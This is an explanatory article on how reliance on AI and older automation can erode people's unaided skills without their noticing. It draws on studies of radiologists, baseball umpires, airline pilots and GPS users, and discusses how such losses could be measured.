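# Unnoticed skill loss from AI use, and whether people can consent to it

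## What does it mean to lose a skill without noticing?

Unnoticed skill loss is a decline in what a person can do without a tool, or a failure to build that ability, that the person does not notice because work with the tool still goes well. Calculators, autopilots and satellite navigation raised the same concern. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it because AI systems now do parts of tasks that used to require trained judgement, such as reading a medical scan or finding the fault in a computer program.

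Consider a hypothetical radiologist who reads breast scans. Before her hospital bought an AI system that marks suspicious areas, she classified 84 out of 100 test scans correctly. Five years later, she gets 90 right with the system on and 72 with it off. Her hospital never turns it off, so she sees only her results with AI and would guess that she could still get 84 right without it. Something similar may have happened to a group of experienced endoscopists in Poland. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) reported that they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before an AI detection tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats the finding as contested.

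The radiologist's 90 is her *assisted performance*, which is how well she and the tool do the task together. Her 72 reflects her *unaided skill*, which is how well she can do the task without the tool. An *unaided test* measures performance with the tool off. A low score is evidence of low skill but not proof, because someone used to having help may try less hard without it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American, describes people who perform well with AI but do not learn as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

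"Unaided" always means without some particular tool, so any claim about a physician's unaided skill has to name that tool. A radiologist without her AI system, for example, still has a digital viewer and an archive of earlier scans. Physicians can lose skills when a machine takes over work they used to do without one, but *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests that the loss may now come more often when a new machine replaces an older one.

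### Skill decay and failure to acquire

Psychologists use "skill" more narrowly than most people do. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, defines skills as learned behaviours, supported by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task effectively. Arithmetic and flying an aeroplane are skills, whereas working memory and selective attention are basic cognitive abilities that many skills draw on. Decades of attempts to train basic abilities have mostly produced gains on the trained task alone, which the review takes as a reason to think that these abilities may also resist erosion. It does not extend this argument to skills, because people acquire and keep them through practice.

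*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to an external aid, as when someone writes a shopping list or asks a chatbot to solve an equation. Offloading can remove the practice a skill depends on, though it is not itself a loss of skill. The effect depends on how much of the skill the person had to begin with.

Someone who already had the skill may suffer *skill decay*, a decline through lack of practice. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) adds that decay is slower the more a person has overlearned the skill, meaning kept practicing after first mastering it. Someone who never had the skill may instead suffer a *failure to acquire* it, because the tool did the work they would have learned from. A likely example is a trainee who has only ever read scans with AI markings on the screen.

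Writers on medicine have several names for these outcomes. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses "deskilling" for skill decay and "upskilling inhibition" for failure to acquire a skill. The physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol, whose terms *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adopts, call failure to acquire "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling" for when a clinician learns a skill wrongly from faulty AI output, which is a different problem from lack of practice. It is simplest to use *deskilling* for both skill decay and failure to acquire whenever reliance on a tool is the cause, and to use the two narrower terms where the difference matters. It often does, because a refresher course may restore a decayed skill, but someone who never had the skill needs to be taught it from the start.

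A whole profession can also lose a skill, once nobody in it remembers how to do the task. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* treats this as separate from deskilling in individuals. Individual losses eventually lead to it, as older practitioners retire or let the skill decay and newcomers never learn it.

Deskilling is easy to confuse with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A radiologist who overrules her own correct reading because the system disagrees shows automation bias, but she may be as skilled as ever. If she is, her readings would recover once the hospital switched the system off, which would not happen if she had lost the skill. The two may still be linked. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that repeated acts of automation bias, each reasonable on its own, wear the skill away.

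### Braverman's older sense of deskilling

Sociologists used the word "deskilling" first, with a different meaning. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman, building on Marx, described how employers reorganise work to gain control over it and make it cheaper. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises the mechanism. Managers study a complex job, break it into simple repetitive operations, keep the planning for themselves and leave workers the execution. The operations need little training, so the labour costs less, and workers no longer oversee the whole process. Many readers have reduced the book to a law that capitalism forces workers into ever simpler tasks, but Braverman considered that claim too simple, as Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out.

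Deskilling in Braverman's sense is a change in a job, while deskilling through reliance on a tool is a change in a person, and either can occur without the other. A coppersmith whose workshop becomes an assembly line may keep every skill but have nowhere to use it. The radiologist has lost twelve points but has the same title and the same list of patients as five years ago.

The two senses also differ in how easily the person affected can notice the change. A worker whose employer has split a job into fragments knows it by the end of the first shift. The radiologist has no comparable sign of her twelve-point drop. Natali and colleagues write that the loss of practised skill "aligns with" Braverman's notion. A causal link is plausible, because a job redesigned around checking AI output gives less practice in diagnosis. But evidence that jobs have become simpler doesn't show that the people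 doing them have become less able, let alone that they have failed to notice.

### How researchers measure self-knowledge

Noticing a skill loss depends on *metacognition*, which means judging and steering one's own thinking, including judging how good one is at a task. Research repeatedly uses two measures of metacognition that capture different things.

*Overestimation* is the amount by which a person's estimate of their own score exceeds their actual score. The radiologist thinks she would score 84 without the system but would actually score 72, so she overestimates her unaided score by 12 points. An estimate below the actual score is underestimation.

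*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone can score badly and still have plenty of it, by being unsure in just the cases that turn out wrong. The usual measure, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out in detail, starts by asking for a confidence rating with every answer. Suppose a reader rates 100 scans, gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and marks each reading as high, medium or low in confidence:

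- Of the 80 right readings, 60% carry high confidence, 30% medium and 10% low.
- Of the 20 wrong readings, 20% carry high confidence, 30% medium and 50% low.

The line between "confident" and "not confident" can be drawn in more than one place. If only high ratings count as confident, the reader was confident in 60% of the right readings and 20% of the wrong ones. If medium ratings count too, the figures are 90% and 50%. Each placing of the line gives a point on a graph, with the share of wrong readings counted as confident along the bottom and the share of right ones up the side. Joining the points from corner to corner gives a curve, and the measure is the area under it, here 0.76. If someone picked one right and one wrong reading at random, the right one would have the higher confidence rating 76% of the time, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means the reader's confidence is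 no better than chance at telling right readings from wrong ones, and an area of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The area does not depend on a person's overall confidence, so a reader who raises every rating by the same amount keeps the same area, provided no rating is capped at the top of the scale. The area does vary with the difficulty of the task. Fleming and Lau warn that the same person will appear more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. A good AI tool changes how often people are right, so a raw comparison of areas with and without the tool mixes a change in accuracy with a change in self-knowledge.

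Their preferred remedy uses d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, such as benign and malignant. A researcher can use the person's confidence ratings to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce those ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives *metacognitive efficiency*. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges their own answer.

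These figures show how well someone knows their present performance under the conditions of the test. A researcher can collect all of them in one afternoon, so they don't show whether that person would notice a decline over five years.

### Three errors

A person who works with AI can misjudge how well they perform with it, misjudge their current skill without it, or fail to notice that their unaided skill has changed over time. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for four radiologists. Each cell shows the actual figure, then the one the radiologist believes.

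| Radiologist | With AI, today | Without AI, five years ago | Without AI, today | Change without AI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 / 97 | 84 / 84 | 84 / 84 | 0 / 0 | Misjudges assisted performance |
| Ben | 90 / 90 | 72 / 84 | 72 / 84 | 0 / 0 | Misjudges present unaided skill |
| Carla | 90 / 90 | 84 / 72 | 72 / 72 | −12 / 0 | Misses the change |
| The radiologist of the opening example | 90 / 90 | 84 / 84 | 72 / 84 | −12 / 0 | Misjudges present unaided skill and misses the change |

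Anna has lost no skill, but she overrates the work she does with the system. An experiment that asked people to guess their AI-assisted scores would reveal this, but it would not measure what she can do alone. Ben has lost no skill either. He would always have scored 72 and guessed 84, and AI has no part in his mistake. A single unaided test combined with a single self-estimate cannot distinguish him from the radiologist in the opening example, because both would score 72 and guess 84. Carla knows exactly what she can do today but has forgotten that she used to be better, so she would not count the twelve points she lost as a drawback of the system.

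To show that people miss a decline, then, a study needs unaided scores from at least two points in time and a measure of what participants believe about the difference. Few studies have both, and writers often switch from one error to another without saying so. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) does better than most by separating four things: the output a person produces, their understanding, their self-assessed ability, and their calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy (answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time). But in the central experiment of Koch's synthesis, people judged scores they had earned with AI, while the evidence for weaker understanding comes from students who took a test without it. The experiment therefore concerns Anna's error and cannot establish that the students were making Ben's or Carla's.

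Trainees complicate the third error, because someone who fails to acquire a skill may have no decline to notice. Imagine a trainee whose unaided score rises from 40 to 50 over a year with AI but would have risen to 75 without it. She correctly notices that she has improved. But even perfect knowledge of her own past and present would not reveal the missing 25 points, because she cannot observe how she would have done without AI. A researcher can estimate that gap only by comparing her with similar trainees who worked without the tool.

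### Three grades of "cannot notice"

People who say that a worker "cannot notice" a loss may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that the loss is *unnoticed*, meaning that the signs are there but the person has not put them together. For example, a clinic where the AI system runs only on some days routinely produces unaided results that somebody could compile. A stronger claim is that the loss *cannot be noticed from inside ordinary work*. In the hospital of the opening example, every scan arrives with AI markings, so there are no unaided results to examine, however honest or attentive people are. An hour-long unaided test would provide them. The strongest claim is that *no test could find* the loss. This claim can be set aside, because unaided skill is how well a person does the task without the tool, and a loss that could not affect any unaided performance would not be a loss of skill.

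Distinguishing the grades reconciles two claims in the medical literature that seem to contradict each other. Natali and colleagues call deskilling gradual and "often imperceptible". *AI as Teammate* calls the decay of existing skills the most visible of the harms it discusses, because a clinician who once passed an assessment will do worse on the next. Both can be right if clinicians are assessed without the tool. If examiners allow the tool, they measure assisted performance and don't see the decline.

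Some people notice that they are losing skills. Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?* relays one software developer's account to MIT Technology Review that AI tools had weakened his coding instincts. In a 2026 survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But worrying about skill loss is not the same as noticing it, since a physician can expect AI to erode skills without knowing whether it has eroded hers. According to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, professionals may be unaware of how far their skills have decayed, but they also tend to play down the decay because admitting it looks bad. A professional who tells an interviewer that her skills are as good as ever may therefore be unaware of a loss or unwilling to admit it.

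The earliest paper on AI and deskilling in medicine that Natali and colleagues review dates from 2016. In a 2024 article, the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argue that frequent use of AI assistants may speed up the decay of experts' skills and hinder learners from developing theirs. Both groups may be unaware of this because they go on doing the task and the results stay good. Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who understands what matters to the decision. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, such consent is in doubt, because users would be accepting a loss they cannot see. Human oversight of AI is also in doubt, because the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes may no longer be able to and would not know it.

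## Why would someone fail to notice that a skill is fading?

In a 2024 article, Macnamara and colleagues contrast two ways of getting out of practice. Someone who gives up a task knows they have stopped, but someone who keeps doing it with AI has stopped only the thinking it involves, such as deciding whether a shadow on a scan deserves a second look, and an ordinary working day gives them no reason to feel rusty. One of the article's examples is a surgeon whose operations still go well with an AI assistant. She may never ask herself whether she could choose the right technique or navigate difficult anatomy without it.

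People may also fail to notice that a skill is fading because of the results they see, how easily AI answers arrive, their habit of counting a tool's knowledge as their own, or mistaken beliefs about forgetting. All of these could affect the same person.

### Out of practice without having stopped

Macnamara and colleagues argue that mainly mental skills fade faster in disuse than mainly physical ones, and that AI assistants take over more of the thinking than earlier automation did. An autopilot follows fixed rules and hands control back when conditions leave its normal range, whereas a diagnostic assistant suggests what an image means. They infer that regular use of AI will probably erode skill more than regular use of an autopilot does. They also argue that the people affected may not realise their skills are fading.

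The article is theoretical, and Macnamara (2026) lists it in a CV among publications with no original data. At the time, the team knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The team proposed both the decay and the lack of awareness as questions for researchers to test. Some members have since begun that testing with a 2025 study of how AI assistants affect people learning to navigate in keyhole surgery.

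Most research on skill decay is about people who have stopped using a skill completely. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports. The earlier reviews it builds on had found that skills decay more after longer periods of non-use. A radiologist who reads scans with AI every day has no period of non-use that such an analysis could include.

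Baseball offers a rare chance to compare skill loss from relying on a machine with skill loss from not working at all. Professional leagues gave umpires robot assistance in calling balls and strikes, then took it away. The economist Sungwoo Cho studied the effect on their calls in a working paper, whose abstract appears in a research digest by Lewis (2024) in *Guesstimates*. Accuracy rose while the umpires had the robot and fell well below its original level after the leagues removed it. The fall was steeper for umpires who had used the robot longer, and it affected both highly skilled and inexperienced umpires. Umpires who had missed an entire season during the COVID-19 pandemic lost much less accuracy.

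So umpires who kept working with the robot's help lost more skill than umpires who did not work at all. If that holds in other jobs, the people with the least reason to suspect a loss may have the largest one. Cho also found that the umpires who had used the robot got worse at judging whether a runner was safe, which the robot had never helped them with. But Cho measured the umpires' calls and not their opinion of themselves, so the study supports Macnamara's first step but does not test the second.

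### Good joint results can hide a loss

Even a person who watches their results closely may see little change, because a good tool makes up for most of the skill they lose. Suppose an AI system catches 90 of every 100 faults in a batch of components, and the inspector working alongside it would catch 70 by herself. If she is as good at spotting the 10 faults the system misses as any others, she catches 7 of them, leaving 3 that neither catches. Years later, she would catch only 40 in 100 by herself. She now catches 4 of the system's 10 misses, leaving 6. Her unaided detection rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, but the share of faults that she and the system catch together has dropped by only 3, from 97% to 94%.

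In general, if the system catches a share *a* of the faults and the person catches a share *h*, then (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) of them slip past both. When *h* falls by some amount, the joint result falls by only (1 − *a*) times that amount. A better tool therefore hides more of the loss:

| Faults the system catches | Slip past both, inspector at 70% | Slip past both, inspector at 40% | Drop in the joint result |
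|---|---|---|---|
| None (no system) | 30 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 30 points |
| 50% | 15 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 15 points |
| 90% | 3 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 3 points |
| 99% | 0.3 in 100 | 0.6 in 100 | 0.3 points |

The number of missed faults doubles in every row, so a company that counted misses instead of catches would get a clearer signal. But neither the person nor the system caught these faults, and many are discovered late or never. They are also few, so the count can rise by chance. At 100 faults a year, in about one year out of twelve, six or more would get past both the 90% system and an inspector who had lost no skill.

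An upgrade to the system can completely hide the inspector's loss of skill. If the system's detection rate rises from 90% to 95% while the inspector's falls from 70% to 40%, the two together miss 3 faults in 100, the same as before. Anyone looking at the joint figure would conclude that nothing had changed.

Tennis umpires now work with Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball, and their individual performance has diverged from the joint performance. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?*, a researcher named Martin explains that the study measured how good the umpires are, not how good the final decisions are. "Final decisions are way better," Martin says. A tournament that recorded only final decisions would see an improvement even if its umpires had become worse.

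The calculation assumes that the inspector never dismisses a correct alarm, and that she is equally likely to catch a fault whether or not the system catches it. The second assumption, *independence*, will often be false, since a fault that is hard for software to detect may also be hard for a person. Suppose that at her best she still catches 70 faults, but 67 are among the 90 the system catches and only 3 are among the 10 it misses. After her decline she catches 39 from the first group and 1 from the second, or 40 in total. The number of faults that both miss rises from 7 to 9. They miss more than they would under independence, yet her 30-point loss lowers their combined catch rate by only 2 points.

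Masking is weaker if she loses the ability to catch the faults that the system misses. If she went from catching 7 of those 10 faults to catching none, the number they both miss would rise from 3 to 10. It could not rise further, because the system would still catch the other 90.

Independence also fails when people look less carefully because a tool is there. Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which people inspected circuit boards for defects, some of them alongside a robot called Panda. Those working with Panda caught fewer defects late in the task, after they had seen it flag many correctly. Yet they rated their own effort and performance about the same as the people who worked without it did. Nobody loses a skill in one session, so this was a lapse of attention, and it would presumably end once the robot was gone. The joint result can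 hide a loss of skill, but it can also wrongly suggest one, because a rise in missed faults could come from inattention while the inspector's skill is intact.

### Answers that arrive without effort

People also judge their ability by how a task feels. A complex page feels much harder to read than a simple one, even if the reader understands both equally well. Getting stuck prompts a person to slow down and check, and if the task used to be easy, it suggests that they have got worse at it. When an AI system supplies a finished answer, the person doesn't get stuck, so they miss a warning they would otherwise have had without a formal test.

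Even without AI, how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how skilled someone is. Simon and Bjork (2001) studied people learning a motor skill and concluded that they judged how well they had learned it by how easily they could perform it at the time. A tool also makes the task easier, and people can't tell from the feeling alone whether the ease comes from the tool or from their own skill. A radiologist who finishes her scans early, for example, could credit her twenty years of experience or the software.

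Well-written output makes the problem worse. Koch describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read a language model's explanations of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that readers may also think more highly of their own understanding, because it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from having read a fluent one. This is a conjecture based on the experiment, which measured the effect on people's confidence in the AI.

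*AI as Teammate* mentions a case that is closer to the worry about skill. A second-year resident had an AI-generated clinical note with flawless structure and detail, but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked. Without that question the gap would have gone unnoticed, because nothing in the note itself would have troubled a reader. The case does not show whether the resident had lost the ability to reason about such a patient, had never had it, or had not tried that day.

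There is little direct evidence for the general claim about effort, known as the loss of "metacognitive friction". *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) traces it to conceptual and narrative papers. The review collected 584 empirical papers on how digital technology harms thinking, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Self-reports are especially unreliable here because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The review also searched only for papers on harm, so it can't show how often AI leaves thinking unaffected or improves it.

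Not all AI output has this effect. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's knowledge of their own abilities, as long as the explanations made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. A system that shows a radiologist where her reading of a scan differs from its own restores some of the friction that is lost when it just gives her a finished answer.

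### Counting the tool's knowledge as one's own

People with easy access to knowledge may come to think they possess it. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested this with internet search in 2015. Some participants looked up explanations online, for questions such as how a zip works, while others did not search. Everyone then rated how well they could answer new questions on unrelated subjects. People who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about the new subjects. Fisher and colleagues ran nine experiments in all, and they attribute the higher ratings to people mistaking access to information for understanding of it. The experiments measured what people believe they know and were not designed to show that searching makes anyone know less.

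Watching someone else perform has a similar effect. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with 2,225 participants and found that the more often people watched a skill, the more they believed they could perform it, but their performance did not improve to match. Viewers mistook being able to follow the performance for knowing how to do it. A little direct experience of the activity reduced this overconfidence. The parallel with AI is inexact, because reviewing an AI system's work involves more than watching. But a programmer who reads a hundred AI-written functions a week still sees a lot of skilled work that they did not do themselves.

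AI can also influence self-confidence more directly. In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch summarises, people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident system stayed more confident after it was removed. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Most of the evidence on AI and self-assessment concerns how people rate their assisted work. This experiment is closer to the radiologist's situation because people were judging themselves without the system.

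Macnamara and colleagues apply to learners three illusions described by the researchers Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett. A trainee may believe that she understands something more deeply than she does. She may believe that she has considered every possibility when she has considered only those the AI offered. She may also believe that the AI is objective and overlook the biases of its developers and training data. The second illusion is the hardest for her to correct while working, because the screen doesn't show her the diagnoses that the AI failed to suggest.

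These findings explain how someone could overrate their ability, but not yet how they could miss a decline. A radiologist who always overrated herself by 12 points would still see her estimate fall from 96 to 84 as her skill fell from 84 to 72. To hide the decline, the overestimate has to grow as the skill shrinks. This could happen if people mistake the tool's knowledge for their own. They would then judge their ability by the combined performance, which stays the same as the tool does more of the work and they do less. That is a reasonable prediction, but testing it would require following the same people for months or years, which these experiments did not do.

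### Wrong beliefs about forgetting

People who haven't seen how they perform without AI, and who don't feel the work getting harder, could still infer that their skill has faded. A radiologist whose software has marked her scans for five years could reason that she has probably lost some of her ability to read them unaided. To estimate realistically how much, she would need to know roughly how fast skills fade.

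Most people seem to believe that skills fade more slowly than they do. *(Inaccurate) Beliefs about Skill Decay* (Connolly et al., 2024) reports five studies of these beliefs, which the physician Dinerstein describes in detail in *When AI Takes Over* (2025). In the first three, people recruited online learned to translate Latin, predict the output of computer code, or trace a line on a screen using a mouse with its directions reversed. They predicted how well they would do on another test, then took it one, two or three weeks later.

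Participants expected to get worse, but they underestimated how much. On average, the decline they expected was 47% of the actual decline in Latin, 41% in coding and 72% in tracing. Neither the length of the break nor a person's initial skill reliably affected the size of the error. Over a two-week break, however, older participants lost more skill and were less aware of the loss.

The fourth study asked people twice to predict their skill loss, once straight after they had learned the skill and again two weeks later, just before the retest. The second prediction was 42% more accurate but still underestimated the real loss by 36%. This result is the most relevant of the five to whether people notice skill loss, because the decline had already happened by the second prediction. The first was only a forecast, and someone can be bad at forecasting a loss yet able to recognise it when it comes.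 When they made the second prediction, participants underestimated their loss even though they knew how well they had once done and that they had not practised since.

Connolly and colleagues used the fifth study to look for the cause. They asked a new group to predict how much other people's skills would decline, given that those people had received no training, a little or a lot. The results bear on three possible explanations:

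- People may be unable to imagine being less competent than they feel now. In that case the errors should have grown with the amount of training, and they did not.
- People may want to think well of themselves. The new group had no stake in the answer and made much more accurate predictions than people made about themselves, which suggests that vanity accounts for a good part of the error.
- People may have a wrong idea of how skills fade. The new group still underestimated the decline, so this seems to play a part too.

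Connolly and colleagues also found that average performance, best performance and age all helped to predict participants' later scores. When estimating those scores, participants gave most weight to their best performance and almost none to age. For someone who works with AI, the best performances they remember may well be assisted ones, which would push their estimate higher still, though the study did not test this.

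Research on memory suggests the same thing. Kornell and Bjork describe a "stability bias", a tendency to assume that one's memory will neither improve with further study nor fade with time. Similarly, *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) found that people who had just tried a new product underestimated how quickly they would master it. Together, these errors look more like a habit of assuming that things will stay as they are than like general optimism.

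People know about forgetting, but Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) found that they can use this knowledge only when something draws their attention to it. Asking the same person about several delays had this effect, and so did asking how much they would forget instead of how much they would remember. The wording of a question to professionals may therefore matter a good deal. Asking a radiologist "How much have you lost since the system arrived?" draws her attention to time, and might get a more realistic answer than "How good are you at reading scans without the system?", which draws her attention to her ability.

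None of the people in the studies by Connolly and colleagues used AI, and all of them had stopped practising. In Macnamara's argument, that is the easy case, because they know they are out of practice. If people misjudge the loss this badly when they know they have stopped, we might expect people who think they never stopped to misjudge it even more, though the findings may not carry over to AI users. The participants had only just learned their skills, while a radiologist has practised hers for decades, and well-practised skills decay more slowly. A person working with AI also keeps some practice, so there may be less loss to misjudge, although Cho's umpires are a reason not to rely on that. And a gap of a few weeks may not be a good guide to a slow decline over years.

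Ageing provides some evidence on slower declines. Mazzonna and Peracchi found that older people tend to underestimate how far their own thinking has declined, according to an abstract Cowen (2024) reposted in *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* People who were unaware of a severe decline were also more likely to lose wealth. This is only an analogy, because the cause is age rather than disuse, but it does show that people can miss a substantial change in themselves over a long period.

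### Is decay the easiest loss to see?

*AI as Teammate* argues that decay is the most visible kind of deskilling, which seems at odds with people failing to notice it. Its argument rests on the clinician's earlier assessment score. A trainee who never built the skill has no such score to fall below, and someone who learned it wrongly may look like someone who learned it properly.

But the earlier score helps only where unaided tests continue. Cho could see the umpires' decline because the leagues removed the robot and the umpires went on making calls. Researchers could compare the Polish endoscopists' performance with their earlier results because some colonoscopies still took place without AI. The radiologist in the opening example has an earlier score too, but for five years there have been no unaided results to compare it with.

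So the argument is right about what a test can show, but it has little bearing on what people notice when nobody tests them. Many professionals sit their last unaided examination when they qualify, and after that they rely mostly on their own judgement of their skills. *AI as Teammate* itself cites evidence that such judgement can be poor. In a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues, 157 first-year medical students took histories from simulated patients and examined them, and between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done. The students were beginners and weren't using AI, so the finding can't be applied directly to experienced staff, but it does suggest that self-assessment is a weak replacement for a test score.

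People do sometimes have to work unaided, because the system goes down. During an outage, the inspector who works beside a system that catches 90% of faults lets through 60 faults in 100, where she would once have let through 30. Her loss of skill, which normally adds only 3 points to the share of faults missed, now adds 30, just when the company most needs that skill. She may still not recognise the decline, because an outage is a bad day for everyone and gives her an easy excuse for poor results, and a person may need many unaided cases to tell a decline from bad luck.

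## What did autopilots, satellite navigation, calculators and accounting software do to their users' skills?

These four tools are old enough that researchers have studied what people can do without them. Much of this research examines whether unaided skill fell, but far less of it examines whether users knew it had.

| Tool | Did unaided skill fall? | Did users know? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and flight computer | Probably, and more in keeping track of the flight than in handling the controls | Unclear, since the most detailed study did not ask pilots how good they thought they were |
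| Satellite navigation | Possibly, but the links are small and inconsistent | Heavier users tend to rate their sense of direction lower, which does not show that they noticed a change |
| Calculators | Mostly not, where schools built them into teaching | Unclear, though students often miss a calculator's mistakes |
| Accounting software | Yes, by the account of a few users | Not until their employer removed it |

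### Autopilots

Some flying skills fade faster than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but were much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

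Those limits were designed for pilots who stop flying. Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation now does much of the work that used to keep them in practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator to see how much of their skill remained. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along its route.

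The pilots still handled the aircraft well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand without computer guidance. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude five times in 48 attempts when flying that way, and once in 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at the mental side of flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not simply forgotten how to use old equipment. The serious errors came later, when they had to work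 out where they were and what should happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not act on it. When the altimeter gave false readings, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which activates when the wings are about to lose lift. Half of them set it off four times or more.

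About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots stay in practice by following the computer's work and lose the skill if they let their thoughts drift. If so, automation meant to free pilots to follow the flight has made some of them worse at following it, an example of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". But daydreaming during the test could itself cause mistakes, even in a pilot who has lost no skill.

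Another weakness of the experiment as evidence of decline is that the pilots took the test only once. All 16 said they had practised radio navigation thoroughly in their early training, so they had probably once been better at it, but nobody had measured how much better.

Two other studies compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested 66 professional pilots and found that those who had done more hand-flying recently flew more accurately by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, kept to the correct path less closely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These results are compatible with the finding that pilots retain hand-flying skills well, because the studies measured different things.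 Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the ideal path, so they could detect a decline too small for Casner's team to count.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots how often they practised each skill, but not how well they expected to do, so it is unknown whether the pilots thought they were rusty or foresaw how many mistakes they would make. They had reason to suspect that they were rusty, because all 16 said that they never practised navigating by radio beacons alone. Training may have given some of them false reassurance. Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher courses at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that the courses rehearse a few familiar failures.

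The US Federal Aviation Administration has responded by encouraging pilots to fly by hand. In a 2013 safety alert, it asked airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow, and in 2022 it recommended that pilots use their manual skills at some point on most flights. This should help with rusty handling skills, but it may do less for the larger problem in Casner's results, because a pilot can steer by hand while the computer still does all the navigating. His team therefore recommended that pilots also practise navigation and fault diagnosis, or follow the automation more actively, though they doubted whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

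### Satellite navigation

Someone who follows a satnav's spoken directions through a strange town may learn little about that town, but not knowing one town does not make them a worse navigator. To show a loss of skill, researchers have to test people somewhere new without the satnav.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal. The drivers explored two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks and had to learn which paths led to hidden objects. They could work out where the objects lay in relation to the landmarks or memorise a series of turns. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on five of 11 measures. For example, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were weak, between −0.20 and −0.26.

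Such a comparison cannot show whether GPS harmed people's navigation or whether poor navigators bought more GPS devices. The researchers had not planned a second session, and when they invited everyone back about three years later, many of the drivers had moved away or could not be reached. Only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more steeply on three of the 11 measures, including map drawing, where the correlation was −0.52. With so few people, these correlations are very imprecise. The strongest, −0.68, had a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very strong to very weak.

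This small follow-up nevertheless came close to the design needed to study unnoticed loss. Participants took two unaided tests, years apart, and completed a questionnaire on their sense of direction each time. People who had used GPS more did not report a greater fall in their sense of direction, which Dahmani and Bohbot describe as a decline in spatial memory without a matching decline in how people saw themselves. If they are right, people missed a change in their own skill. But the correlation between GPS use and the change in self-rating was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98. That interval covers almost every possible value, so the result is just as compatible with people noticing the change very well.

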